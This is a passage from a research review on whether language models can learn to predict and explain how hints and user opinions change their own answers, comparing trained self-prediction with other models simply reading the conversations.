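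With this improvement, both models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the same conversations. The trained models did slightly better than Opus on the full set of claims, including those with vague causes that the researchers had filtered out. So a model can learn to predict the effects of edits from records of its own behavior, but another capable model can do nearly as well by reading the conversations.

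The cross-trained control also showed no advantage for self-prediction. After training on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li, Guo and colleagues had found such an advantage with the same two models on a hint task, and that Binder and colleagues had found none on a hint task with different models. They raise the possibility that a model must learn the general patterns in its behavior before it can use privileged information, and that varied data makes this first step much longer.

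Drift could also have hidden a small advantage, because the test claims described the original model and each self-trained model had changed. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen with a drift penalty, its ordinary behavior hardly changed and its predictions did not improve. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that the penalty affects whether explanations follow the current model, because Karvonen and colleagues tested only predictions about the original one.

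Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behavior in their own words, with mixed results. When asked to explain an answer, the larger model became better at citing the hint only when the hint had affected that answer (from 59% to 68% correct), but the smaller model did not improve. The trained models' explanations of their natural behavior were specific and confident but often wrong. They helped weak simulators predict the effects of edits, but strong simulators would have predicted better from the conversation alone.

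### One edit or many situations

Blandfort and Pawar's pessimistic results and the more hopeful ones from Guo, Karvonen and their colleagues mostly concern different questions. A model asked whether a hint changed one answer has that prompt in its context, while a model asked whether it tends to follow hints has to answer about thousands of prompts it can't see. A model could be good at the first task and poor at the second, just as Blandfort and Pawar's models learned to predict single responses without learning their rates.

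In principle, a researcher could turn answers to the first question into an answer to the second by asking about many prompts and counting. Let $q$ be the true share of cases in which a hint changes the model's answer. If the model says yes in a share $t$ of those cases and a share $f$ of the others, the share of yes answers is

$$s = tq + f(1-q)$$

The next table applies this to Karvonen and colleagues' trained models. The first two columns of figures are their results for hints in exam questions and for users' opinions about Reddit stories. The last two show the percentage of changed answers we would estimate by counting yes answers if hints really changed 20% or 40% of answers.

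| Model and task | Says yes when the hint mattered | Says yes when it did not | Count if the true share is 20% | Count if the true share is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit | 82% | 9% | 24% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam | 83% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Reddit | 11% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam | 45% | 1% | 10% | 19% |

Only the first model would report roughly how often it follows hints. The second would greatly overstate the rate, and the third would report almost never following them, even though training had made all of them better at judging single cases. A researcher who knew $t$ and $f$ could correct the count, but only if both stayed the same across situations. Real cases would also be harder than the test cases, because the tests left out hints with a moderate effect.

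Blandfort and Pawar's predictions from the exact test items come close to this procedure. Training on properties of single responses raised the average correlation for these predictions from .45 to .50 for Llama and from .23 to .24 for the smaller Qwen model, but lowered it for Gemma and DeepSeek. That training covered features such as the second word of a response, which have little to do with giving in to an objection, so training on the measured effects of objections might help more.

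The disagreement about privileged access is harder to explain, because Karvonen and colleagues and Li, Guo and colleagues both asked about the effects of edits and used the same pair of models. Differences in the variety and amount of training data may explain the disagreement, but nobody has varied either while keeping everything else fixed.

The experiments on rates and on single edits also used different training methods. Guo and colleagues needed a drift penalty for explanations to follow the current model, whereas Blandfort and Pawar describe ordinary fine-tuning on rates, which changed some models' behavior considerably. Repeating the rate experiment with the penalty would show whether drift was part of the problem. Researchers could then grade each report against both the earlier and the current behavior, and train a second model on the same records to see whether it did as well as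 the first.
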